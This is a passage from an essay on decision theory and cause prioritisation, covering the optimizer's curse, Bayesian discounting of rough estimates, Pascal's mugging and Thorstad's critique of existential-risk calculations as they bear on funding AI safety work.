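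Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option is not underestimated on average, whatever the options are worth. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's average overestimate can't be below zero.

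Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment but don't remove it. If three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors are the same size as before, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*.

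Errors that all the estimates share matter less, because they raise or lower every option together. If several AI safety projects all depend on the same P(doom), for instance, an error in it won't affect the choice among them. It will affect a comparison between those projects and malaria nets, because the estimate for malaria nets doesn't use P(doom).

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option's estimate is inflated, but the decision to choose it may be fine. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet when all the errors are about the same size, but it may not be when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose nine of the ten worthless projects have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the tenth, a speculative one, has a standard deviation of 10. The speculative project has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when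 it does, its estimate averages about 9. Even if the other nine were worth 1 each, it would have the highest estimate about 40% of the time.

Someone who ranks causes by their estimates may therefore find AI at the top because it is the best cause, or because its estimates have the widest errors. Coverage Critic (2019), a blog by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that people who compare causes without numbers have the same problem, since they are also choosing among uncertain and possibly biased judgments.

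### Karnofsky's adjustment

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence, combining it with a prior view of how valuable such options usually are, and choosing the option with the highest combined value. If the prior is right, this removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim, however, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from.

The best-known application to charity is a 2011 blog post by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. Karnofsky had met people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value.

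The post explains the adjustment with online reviews. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate builds this preference into its rankings by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

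For charities, Karnofsky uses two normal distributions. One is the prior for the value of an action, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero stands for an average action, and the unit is the typical spread among actions. The other describes the error in the estimate. If somebody estimates a value of *X*, with an error of standard deviation *s*, Bayes's rule says that the probability of each possible true value *v* is proportional to

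exp(−*v*² / 2) × exp(−(*X* − *v*)² / 2*s*²).

Multiplying these and completing the square gives another normal distribution, whose mean is

(*X* / *s*²) / (1 + 1 / *s*²) = *X* / (*s*² + 1).

The discounted estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The less precise the original estimate, the closer the result is to the prior mean.

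Karnofsky then assumes that a back-of-the-envelope estimate of *X* is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so he sets *s* equal to *X*. The adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so above 1, a larger claim lowers the action's adjusted value.

This discount is much stronger than the one people usually apply when they try to be cautious. An advocate may say that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong, a ten-thousandth of an enormous number is still a lot. That discount reduces a claim of one million to 100. Karnofsky's formula reduces it to 0.000001, because the discount grows with the claim.

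More evidence reduces the discount. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky shows that when *K* independent and equally rough estimates agree on *X*, the highest possible adjusted value is √*K* / 2. That is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four, and 5 for a hundred. But separate calculations about the same charity often use the same data and assumptions, so, like the answers of the 241 language models, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent estimates would. Karnofsky therefore prefers to check a charity's claims from different angles, much as a journalist would.

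All of this is consistent with maximising expected value. Toby Ord observed in a comment on the first post that its real objection is to using raw estimates in place of correctly calculated expected values.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim of 1,000 is discounted almost entirely because Karnofsky assumed that its error is also 1,000. He defends this by saying that if he calculated that mosquito nets could save a life for $0.0001, he would immediately suspect a mistake. That is a good reason to let the error grow with the claim, but it doesn't establish how fast the error should grow. Ord suggested that an error of half of *X*, or the square root of *X*, might be more reasonable.

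| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | if it is √*X* | if it is *X*/2 | if it is *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

With an error of √*X*, a larger claim never makes an action look worse, though no claim can be worth more than 1. Another commenter, Ron Noble, objected to the symmetry of the error. A bell curve centred on *X* with a standard deviation of *X* gives a 16% chance that the true value is below zero and a 2% chance that it is below −*X*. On this model, a rough estimate that a charity will save a million lives is also some evidence that it will cause a million deaths. That may be right for a project that could backfire, but most charities that fail do little good or harm.

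The normal prior is also open to question, because its thin tails give extremely low probabilities to values far from the average. Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity more than seven standard deviations above the average has a probability of less than one in hundreds of billions, so someone who held this prior would have to dismiss the eradication of smallpox as a hoax.

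Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, suggests imagining a magical coin to see how extreme such a prior is. The coin always lands heads if a claim is true and is fair otherwise. Forty heads in a row would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about a trillion, which should convince almost anyone of almost anything. But under Karnofsky's prior, it would take about 72 heads in a row before a value of 10 became as probable as a value of 0, and some 720,000 for a value of 1,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk and had an interest in the answer, funded the essay.

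Karnofsky replied that the normal distribution was only an illustration and that the same method could be applied to the logarithm of a charity's value. This gives a log-normal prior, under which charities ten or a hundred times better than the typical one are much less surprising. Suppose the standard deviation among charities is a factor of ten, and one charity is claimed to be 1,000 times as good as the median. If the error in the estimate is also a factor of ten, the charity's expected value is about 119 times the median, or roughly an eighth of the claim. If the error is a factor of 1,000, the expected value falls to 22 times the median. This is not far above the average for all charities, which is 14 times the median because a few excellent ones pull it up. Karnofsky is right that a very rough estimate has little effect under either prior, but the size of the discount differs greatly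 between them.

Kaas argues that only a huge discount would make work on extinction risk a worse choice than the alternatives. One estimate at the time was that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar, compared with one life per $1,000 for international aid. AI risk research would be the worse choice only if that estimate were too high by a factor of more than 8,000. Advocates should find this less reassuring than Kaas suggests, because an error that large is possible. The career estimates discussed earlier differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

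When a project either works as claimed or achieves nothing, the discount depends mainly on how quickly the prior probability falls as the claimed impact rises. Kaas takes a prior under which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger impact is a hundred times as great but a thousand times as rare, so the evidence for it has to be ten times as strong for the two claims to have equal expected value. If it were only ten times as rare, the larger claim would have the higher expected value on equal evidence. Priors that fall this slowly allow Pascal's mugging, because a mugger can always raise the offer faster than the probability falls.

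Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. If you think you see a friend in the street while travelling abroad, the odds against it being them may have been billions to one beforehand, but a good look at their face is enough to recognize them. Evidence that a project will prevent extinction is rarely that clear.

Kaas also warns against discounting twice. The people who made the estimate may already have allowed for the rarity of very good projects. If they had a raw figure of 4 and sensibly reduced it to 2, a donor who treats the 2 as raw and applies the same adjustment will get 1.

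Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answers several of these criticisms. His prior is about how good an action looks beforehand to a well-informed person, not how well it turns out. A naive investor who makes 100 investments may have several enormous successes, even though each investment had a negative expected value beforehand. The eradication of smallpox is therefore a counterexample only if an informed person could have seen in advance how valuable the work was likely to be. Karnofsky also says that thin tails aren't essential to his argument, and offers a version with much fatter ones. But this version compares medians, because the means came out unrealistically high. Expected value is a mean, so this version doesn't show that an expected-value maximiser can ignore the mugger.

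Karnofsky denies that his adjustment rules out work to prevent extinction, which he had long considered a promising cause. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was, but would pay nothing to a stranger in the street who promised the same.

### Probabilities too small to tell apart

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives up his wallet for a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the bargain, and Arnauld asks how well Pascal can judge such probabilities. If the evidence supports 10<sup>−16</sup>, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, but if it supports only 10<sup>−19</sup>, the offer is worth a tenth of a day, which is less than the wallet is worth. Few people could say what in the mugger's appearance would support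 one probability over the other.

If Pascal thinks the two figures are equally likely, his credence should be their average, about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. The offer is then worth 50 days, and he should still accept it. The average of two positive numbers is always at least half of the larger one, so being unsure which figure is right can reduce the offer's value by at most half.

Arnauld finds one case where the doubt does protect Pascal. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10<sup>−16</sup> and half deserve 10<sup>−20</sup>, and Pascal's impressions don't help him tell which are which. A stingier mugger asks for his credence, then promises just enough to make the offer seem worth 1.5 days. If Pascal says 10<sup>−16</sup>, the offer is really worth about 0.75 days, and he should refuse. If he says 10<sup>−20</sup>, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is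 worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who strike him as honest and pay the ones who strike him as liars.

He finds this bizarre and proposes a better policy. If he knows that his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and assign every mugger the average probability. This is good advice for anyone who can't tell two tiny probabilities apart, because it stops a meaningless difference from deciding the matter. But under this policy he would still hand his wallet to a mugger who promised a large enough reward.

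Arnauld then tries a more realistic model, in which Pascal's impressions carry some information but his errors typically span three orders of magnitude. He concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup> by 225, which would be enough to make him refuse an offer that seemed to promise a hundredfold return. But the calculation uses 13/36 for the variance of Pascal's remaining uncertainty, and the correct figure is 36/13. With that figure, the estimate rises to about 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, and Pascal should accept the offer. An estimate of 10<sup>−16</sup>, which he expected before meeting the mugger, rises by a factor of about 1,500.

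When uncertainty about a tiny probability spans several orders of magnitude, it often gives an expected-value maximiser more reason to act, because the highest values dominate the average. To justify keeping his wallet, Pascal would need another principle, such as an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter, or a credence that shrinks as fast as the mugger's offer grows.

Errors of several orders of magnitude are realistic. The college graduates who switched from percentages to odds lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the tournament's team expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, but acknowledged that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

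Russell's Arnauld also imagines twenty-first-century people choosing between nets that ward off fevers and trying to build magical machines that might benefit far more people. Nobody is trying to trick them, and they are doing their best with uncertain numbers. A student considering a career in AI safety is in a similar position. If the student has seen estimates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 26 million for the chance of making the difference, checking the argument for the first will be more useful than refining the second, because the higher estimate largely determines the average unless it is very unlikely to be right.

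### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Doubt about an argument has a different effect when the argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose a careful report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, this is only the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

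P(*X*) = P(*X*, given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*, given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

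One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Smith and Winkler's paper on errors in estimates contained a calculation error. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on them. An argument with 30 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, has a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

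An estimate can also be wrong because the model or theory behind it is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said the chance of a disaster at a particle collider was less than 10<sup>−40</sup>. That figure can't be a reasonable credence unless the chance of such mistakes is almost equally small.

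Sceptics about AI should apply this to their own estimates. The forum commenter who put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years at one in ten million may have good reasons. But if there is a 1% chance that those reasons are mistaken, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. The same applies to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe, but admits a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and would otherwise put the chance of survival at 50%, should be only about 97% sure, which raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 2.6%.

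Moderate estimates change much less. Suppose you think the case for a 10% risk has an even chance of being worthless, and without it you would accept the superforecasters' 0.38%. Your estimate should then be about 5%. Thin evidence can justify halving the estimate, but to bring it down to one in a million you would have to be practically certain that the case for 10% fails. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that thin evidence is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on, but they had damaged seals from earlier flights, which is more direct evidence than anyone has for human extinction.

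### When the doubt is informative

The result in Ord and colleagues' example depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which they admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. If that probability were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would make no difference to the result.

Suppose you have one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and you calculate that your chance of winning is one in 100 million. There may well be a one in 1,000 chance that you have misunderstood something, for instance because somebody has rigged the draw. But you have no reason to think it is rigged in your favour, so your chance of winning is still about one in 100 million. It would be silly to raise that estimate on the grounds that nobody can be that confident about anything.

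Doubt about a safety argument raises the probability of disaster only if you had some reason to fear the disaster before hearing the argument. Suppose an engineer calculates that a dam has a one in a billion chance of failing this year. If the calculation is wrong, you have to rely on what you know about dams in general, which is that they sometimes fail. But if somebody proves that humming a particular tune won't destroy the world, a flaw in the proof is no reason to worry about the tune.

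People sometimes give an untestable scenario a probability of one in a million because anything lower would seem overconfident. Karnofsky describes somebody who reasons this way about a charity that might save 10<sup>50</sup> future lives. Multiplying by one in a million gives 10<sup>44</sup> expected lives, so the person goes from having no idea to being sure that the charity is overwhelmingly valuable. Using one in a million as a default can also make probabilities inconsistent. If two million mutually exclusive scenarios each get that probability, the total is two, but it can't exceed one.

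According to Ord and colleagues, some people had objected that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that it is safe. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it. So a scenario needs at least a mechanism before doubt about the case against it should carry much weight. Advocates of AI safety can describe one, in which people build systems more capable than themselves and fail to control them. Advocates and sceptics disagree about how probable that mechanism is, and pointing out that sceptics are fallible doesn't settle the disagreement.

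A second, independent argument can remove most of the doubt. Suppose two reports use unrelated methods to estimate the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the probability of catastrophe in that case is still one in 1,000, the total probability drops from one in a million with one report to about two in a billion with both. The benefit is much smaller if both reports rely on the same theory.

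Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept a probability of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they were right would raise it to about one in ten million. In the comments on his 2011 post, Karnofsky objected that this is the kind of percentage discount he had warned against. Ord answered that the method is consistent with Bayes's rule and that a log-normal prior would be wrong for such cases. Weighting the two estimates this way is valid if 10% is a fair estimate of the chance that they are right. The same reasoning is dangerous in Pascal's mugging because the mugger can choose the stakes after hearing the percentage.

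The two adjustments also apply to different quantities. Ord and colleagues adjust the probability that a catastrophe will happen, while Karnofsky adjusts the value of a particular action and says he doesn't want people to lower a probability merely because it is uncertain. Someone can therefore consistently raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from one in a billion to one in a million and still discount a charity's claim to reduce that risk. A flaw in the sceptic's argument would mean there is more risk to reduce, but it wouldn't be evidence that the charity can reduce it.

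## How much is a small reduction in extinction risk worth?

People who agree on how much a project would lower extinction risk can still disagree about what that reduction is worth. Gowers's figure of eight million lives counts only people now alive, and writers who also count future generations can reach totals a million times higher for the same cut of 0.1 percentage points. Most of the difference depends on how long they think humanity would last if it avoided extinction.

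### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a hundred years, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth at least 100 million lives:

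10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>.

If people settle space and future minds run on computers, Bostrom estimates that there is room for 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, lowering extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures give a value ten billion times larger, but the numbers are so large that the error doesn't change his conclusion.

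Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thinks the rule should usually guide people who want to benefit humankind as a whole, though it isn't absolute because there are other moral aims. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever somebody lives it, and that two good lives are worth twice as much as one.

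### One century's risk and a billion years' risk

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts those moral assumptions for the sake of argument. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he objects to how such calculations treat risk and population. The figures here come from the working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

Thorstad's first correction concerns the difference between period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one century, and cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many centuries. If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is

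(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

and the cumulative risk is 1 minus this. Even a modest period risk leaves little chance of a very long future.

| Risk per century | Expected number of centuries survived | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 5 billion | practically zero |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
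| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99% | 37% |

For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6, but the formula gives 1.8.) Bostrom says people who have studied the subject typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, about a hundred thousand times higher.

Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction is therefore harder to achieve than it looks if it refers to the cumulative risk, because most of that risk lies in distant centuries that people alive today can do little about. If it refers only to the risk this century, it is much easier to achieve but no longer secures 10<sup>16</sup> lives, because the survivors still have to get through all the later centuries.

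Toby Ord defended Bostrom in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argued that a project doesn't have to lower the risk in later centuries itself, as long as there is some chance that the risk will fall anyway. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low risk is possible. Ord thinks a one in a million chance of reaching such a level would be enough for Bostrom's calculation.

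Ord's defence doesn't work for the conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. A one in a million chance of that many lives is 10<sup>10</sup> expected lives, so reducing extinction risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> would save 100 expected lives, not 100 million. His defence works if humanity may settle space, or if lasting safety is much more likely than one in a million, as he believes it is.

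### Surviving one danger and meeting another

A project that protects people from one danger leaves them exposed to the others, which together make up the background risk. Thorstad shows how much this can matter with a model of biological risks from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They estimated the cost of saving a year of life by improving health systems around the world, using the formula

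*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*).

Here *C* is the cost, $250 billion for a century of protection. *N* is the expected number of biological extinction events in a century, and *R* is the share of them that the spending would prevent, which they set at 1%. *L* is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy, which they set at 10<sup>16</sup>, or a population of ten billion for a million years.

They estimated *N* in three ways. First, they used a survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. Second, they multiplied the chance that research on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic by a "somewhat arbitrary" 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would end humanity. Third, they extrapolated from past attacks and wars, in which higher death tolls are rarer by a fairly regular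 ratio. On this pattern, about one biological or chemical attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people.

Thorstad kept these inputs but added a risk of extinction from all causes, set at either 1% or 20% per century. He also calculated what happens if the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century.

| Basis for *N* | Original cost per life-year | Cut in every century, total risk 1% | Cut in every century, total risk 20% | Cut in this century, total risk 1% | Cut in this century, total risk 20% |
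|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $0.25–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $25–$500 | $250–$10,000 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $30–$1,500 | $12,500–$625,000 | $3,000–$150,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Attacks and wars | $18–$50 | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

The survey row corrects two errors in the working paper. The paper misprints the lowest probability as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which makes the highest costs a tenth of what they should be. It also gives $13 where its assumptions imply $25.

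The last two columns are the fairest comparison with the original, because the $250 billion buys only one century of protection. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per life-year, which is what the best global health charities spend to save lives. With a total risk of 20%, none of the estimates for a cut in this century's risk meets that benchmark. Some are still within what a rich country's health service may pay, which is up to $100,000 for a year of life in good health.

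*High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, gives the general formula. If the risk is *r* in every century, people who survive this century can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is therefore worth

*f* × *v* / *r*,

where *v* is the value of one century of human life.

### The same calculation for AI

In an invented example, Earth could support ten billion people for the next million years, but the risk of extinction is 16% in every century. An AI safety programme lowers this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, to 15.9%.

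Multiplying the reduction by everything at stake gives 10<sup>10</sup> people × 10<sup>6</sup> years × 0.001 = 10<sup>13</sup> life-years. But at 16% per century, survivors can expect only 6.25 centuries, not 10,000. The programme is therefore worth

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.001 / 0.16 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> life-years,

because ten billion people live 10<sup>12</sup> life-years in a century. The correction divides the answer by 1,600. What remains is still equivalent to about 60 million lives of a hundred years each.

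Thorstad points out that a higher *r* makes the same reduction less valuable, because the people it saves are more likely to die out soon afterwards. This is surprising because advocates usually stress how high the risk is. If the risk in the example were 1% per century instead of 16%, the programme would be worth sixteen times as much. Ord noted that he had made broadly the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

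This applies only to cuts of a fixed number of percentage points. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century's value whatever *r* is, because a higher *r* means more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. Also, only the risk in later centuries lowers the value of a fixed cut. If AI raised this century's risk to 50% but later centuries stayed at 16%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points this century would be worth the same as before. A high P(doom) therefore weakens the case for AI safety only if similar dangers will continue in later centuries.

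*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a related effect on people's incentives. In its model, an individual may die in any period with probability *m*, and humanity may die out with probability *M*. A selfish person discounts the future for both reasons. Someone who cares about their descendants gives less weight to *m*, because children can replace the people who die, but still discounts for *M*, because extinction would leave no descendants. The paper concludes that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. However, the model keeps *M* constant, and a project that ended the danger for good would also remove this reason for impatience.

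### How many people would there be?

Thorstad's remaining correction is to replace Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>, the number of people Earth could support, with a forecast of how many people will live. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. They think the world's birth rate has probably fallen below replacement level for the first time this year.

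Over a long period, small differences in birth rates greatly change how many people will ever be born. If each generation is four-fifths the size of the one before, all future generations together will be only four times as large as the present one. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who find that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity. With the 8.3 billion people alive today, the total is at most about 38 billion, so cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth at most about 38 million lives.

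A projection like this depends on people having small families for many centuries. Some groups have much larger families than others and might eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children don't always share their parents' views on family size. Both points are good reasons to doubt a rapid recovery, but they are a weak basis for predicting behaviour in a thousand years. Ord thinks the number of people a place can support is a better rough guide over such periods than present trends, though he would include permanent decline as a possibility.

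Thorstad also tests a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to settle the stars within a thousand years and spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before they move on, which makes the expansion twenty times slower and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century. Anyone who uses a number such as 10<sup>52</sup> therefore has to say how fast people would spread as well as how far they could go.

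### Is the present unusually dangerous?

If the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, a small reduction regains most of its lost value. Thorstad calls this assumption about risk the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Many advocates accept some version of it. For example, 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* describes the present as the start of "the most dangerous epoch in human history".

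There is good evidence that humanity didn't face such high risks in the past. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1% per century. A 16% risk this century would be more than a hundred times that.

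The comparison with the past doesn't show that later centuries will be safer. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful still. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the danger to pass:

- Humanity may become wiser. Sagan thought that our power had grown faster than our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that a country with 5% of the world's people ignores at most 95% of those at risk. Uniting the world would therefore give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is too little to explain a fall in risk by a factor of thousands.
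- Richer societies may buy more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a growth model in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, so they spend more on protection. But the model assumes that consumption causes the risk and that societies spend their money optimally. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it.
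- People may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

Thorstad is right that none of these gives much reason to expect risk to fall steeply within a century or two. But the most important possibility for an argument about AI is that AI itself will end the dangerous period, and he leaves this out because he considers the subject too difficult to cover in the same paper.

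*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a blog post replying to Thorstad, explains why. Nuclear war is a risk for as long as the weapons exist, so the cumulative danger keeps growing. The arrival of AI much more capable than people may be a one-time transition. If humanity survives it, that risk may be over, and a well-behaved AI might then protect people from other risks. The 16% risk per century in the example above would mean that humanity faced a new danger as great as AI every hundred years.

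The post admits that some risk might remain unless one benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. This condition is uncomfortable because people also fear permanent rule by an AI. Still, it would be odd to be certain that the danger from AI will return at full strength every century.

The value of reducing the risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad considers a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.01%. The project is worth 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, and 27 if it lasts ten. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the project is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the risk falls.

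### Is some chance of lasting safety enough?

An advocate doesn't have to be sure that the danger will pass. The blog post gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why the estimate wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgment.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls almost to zero after this century. The safety programme in the example then gains 5% of 10<sup>13</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, life-years. This is about eighty times its value if the risk stays at 16% for ever. A credence of 1 in 1,600 in lasting safety would double the programme's value.

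Uncertainty about the level of risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which implies that humanity has one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. A rate of 0.01% per year gives a 37% chance of survival. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at 18%, the average of the two results. Averaging the *rates* instead would give only 0.4%. Almost all of the 18% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct, and Thorstad's fixed rates don't account for this uncertainty.

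None of this requires tiny probabilities. In the example, the chance that the programme prevents extinction and humanity then lasts for a million years is 0.1% × 5%, or 1 in 20,000. People take precautions against much less likely events. The conclusion would also change if evidence lowered the credence in lasting safety. If that credence fell from 5% to 1 in 20,000, the possibility of lasting safety would add only 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> life-years, less than a tenth of the programme's value in the first few centuries.

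Other versions of the reply do depend on tiny probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, also wrote a critique of Thorstad, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025). The critique starts with moderate probabilities, supposing a 10% chance that humanity could in principle make the risk almost zero and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together, these make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if survival were guaranteed, but the case for preventing it is still strong if the future could be very large.

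He then gives Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives a 0.01% chance of being right and multiplies by a risk reduction of one in 10<sup>20</sup>, which yields 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives. But the chance that the estimate is right and the reduction prevents extinction is only one in 10<sup>24</sup>. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a chance of keeping his promise that is a hundred million times higher. Bentham's Bulldog then considers even larger futures, including infinite ones, which bring back the problems of Pascal's original wager.

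Whether "some credence is enough" amounts to a mugging therefore depends on whether lowering the credence can defeat the argument. If the future at stake is a million years on Earth, a sceptic can win by showing that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, but showing this makes no practical difference when 10<sup>52</sup> lives or more are at stake, because the advocate can always point to a larger future. The reply also changes what the advocate has to defend, since someone who expects AI to make humanity safe for a million years must believe both that AI is dangerous and that it can remove every other danger.

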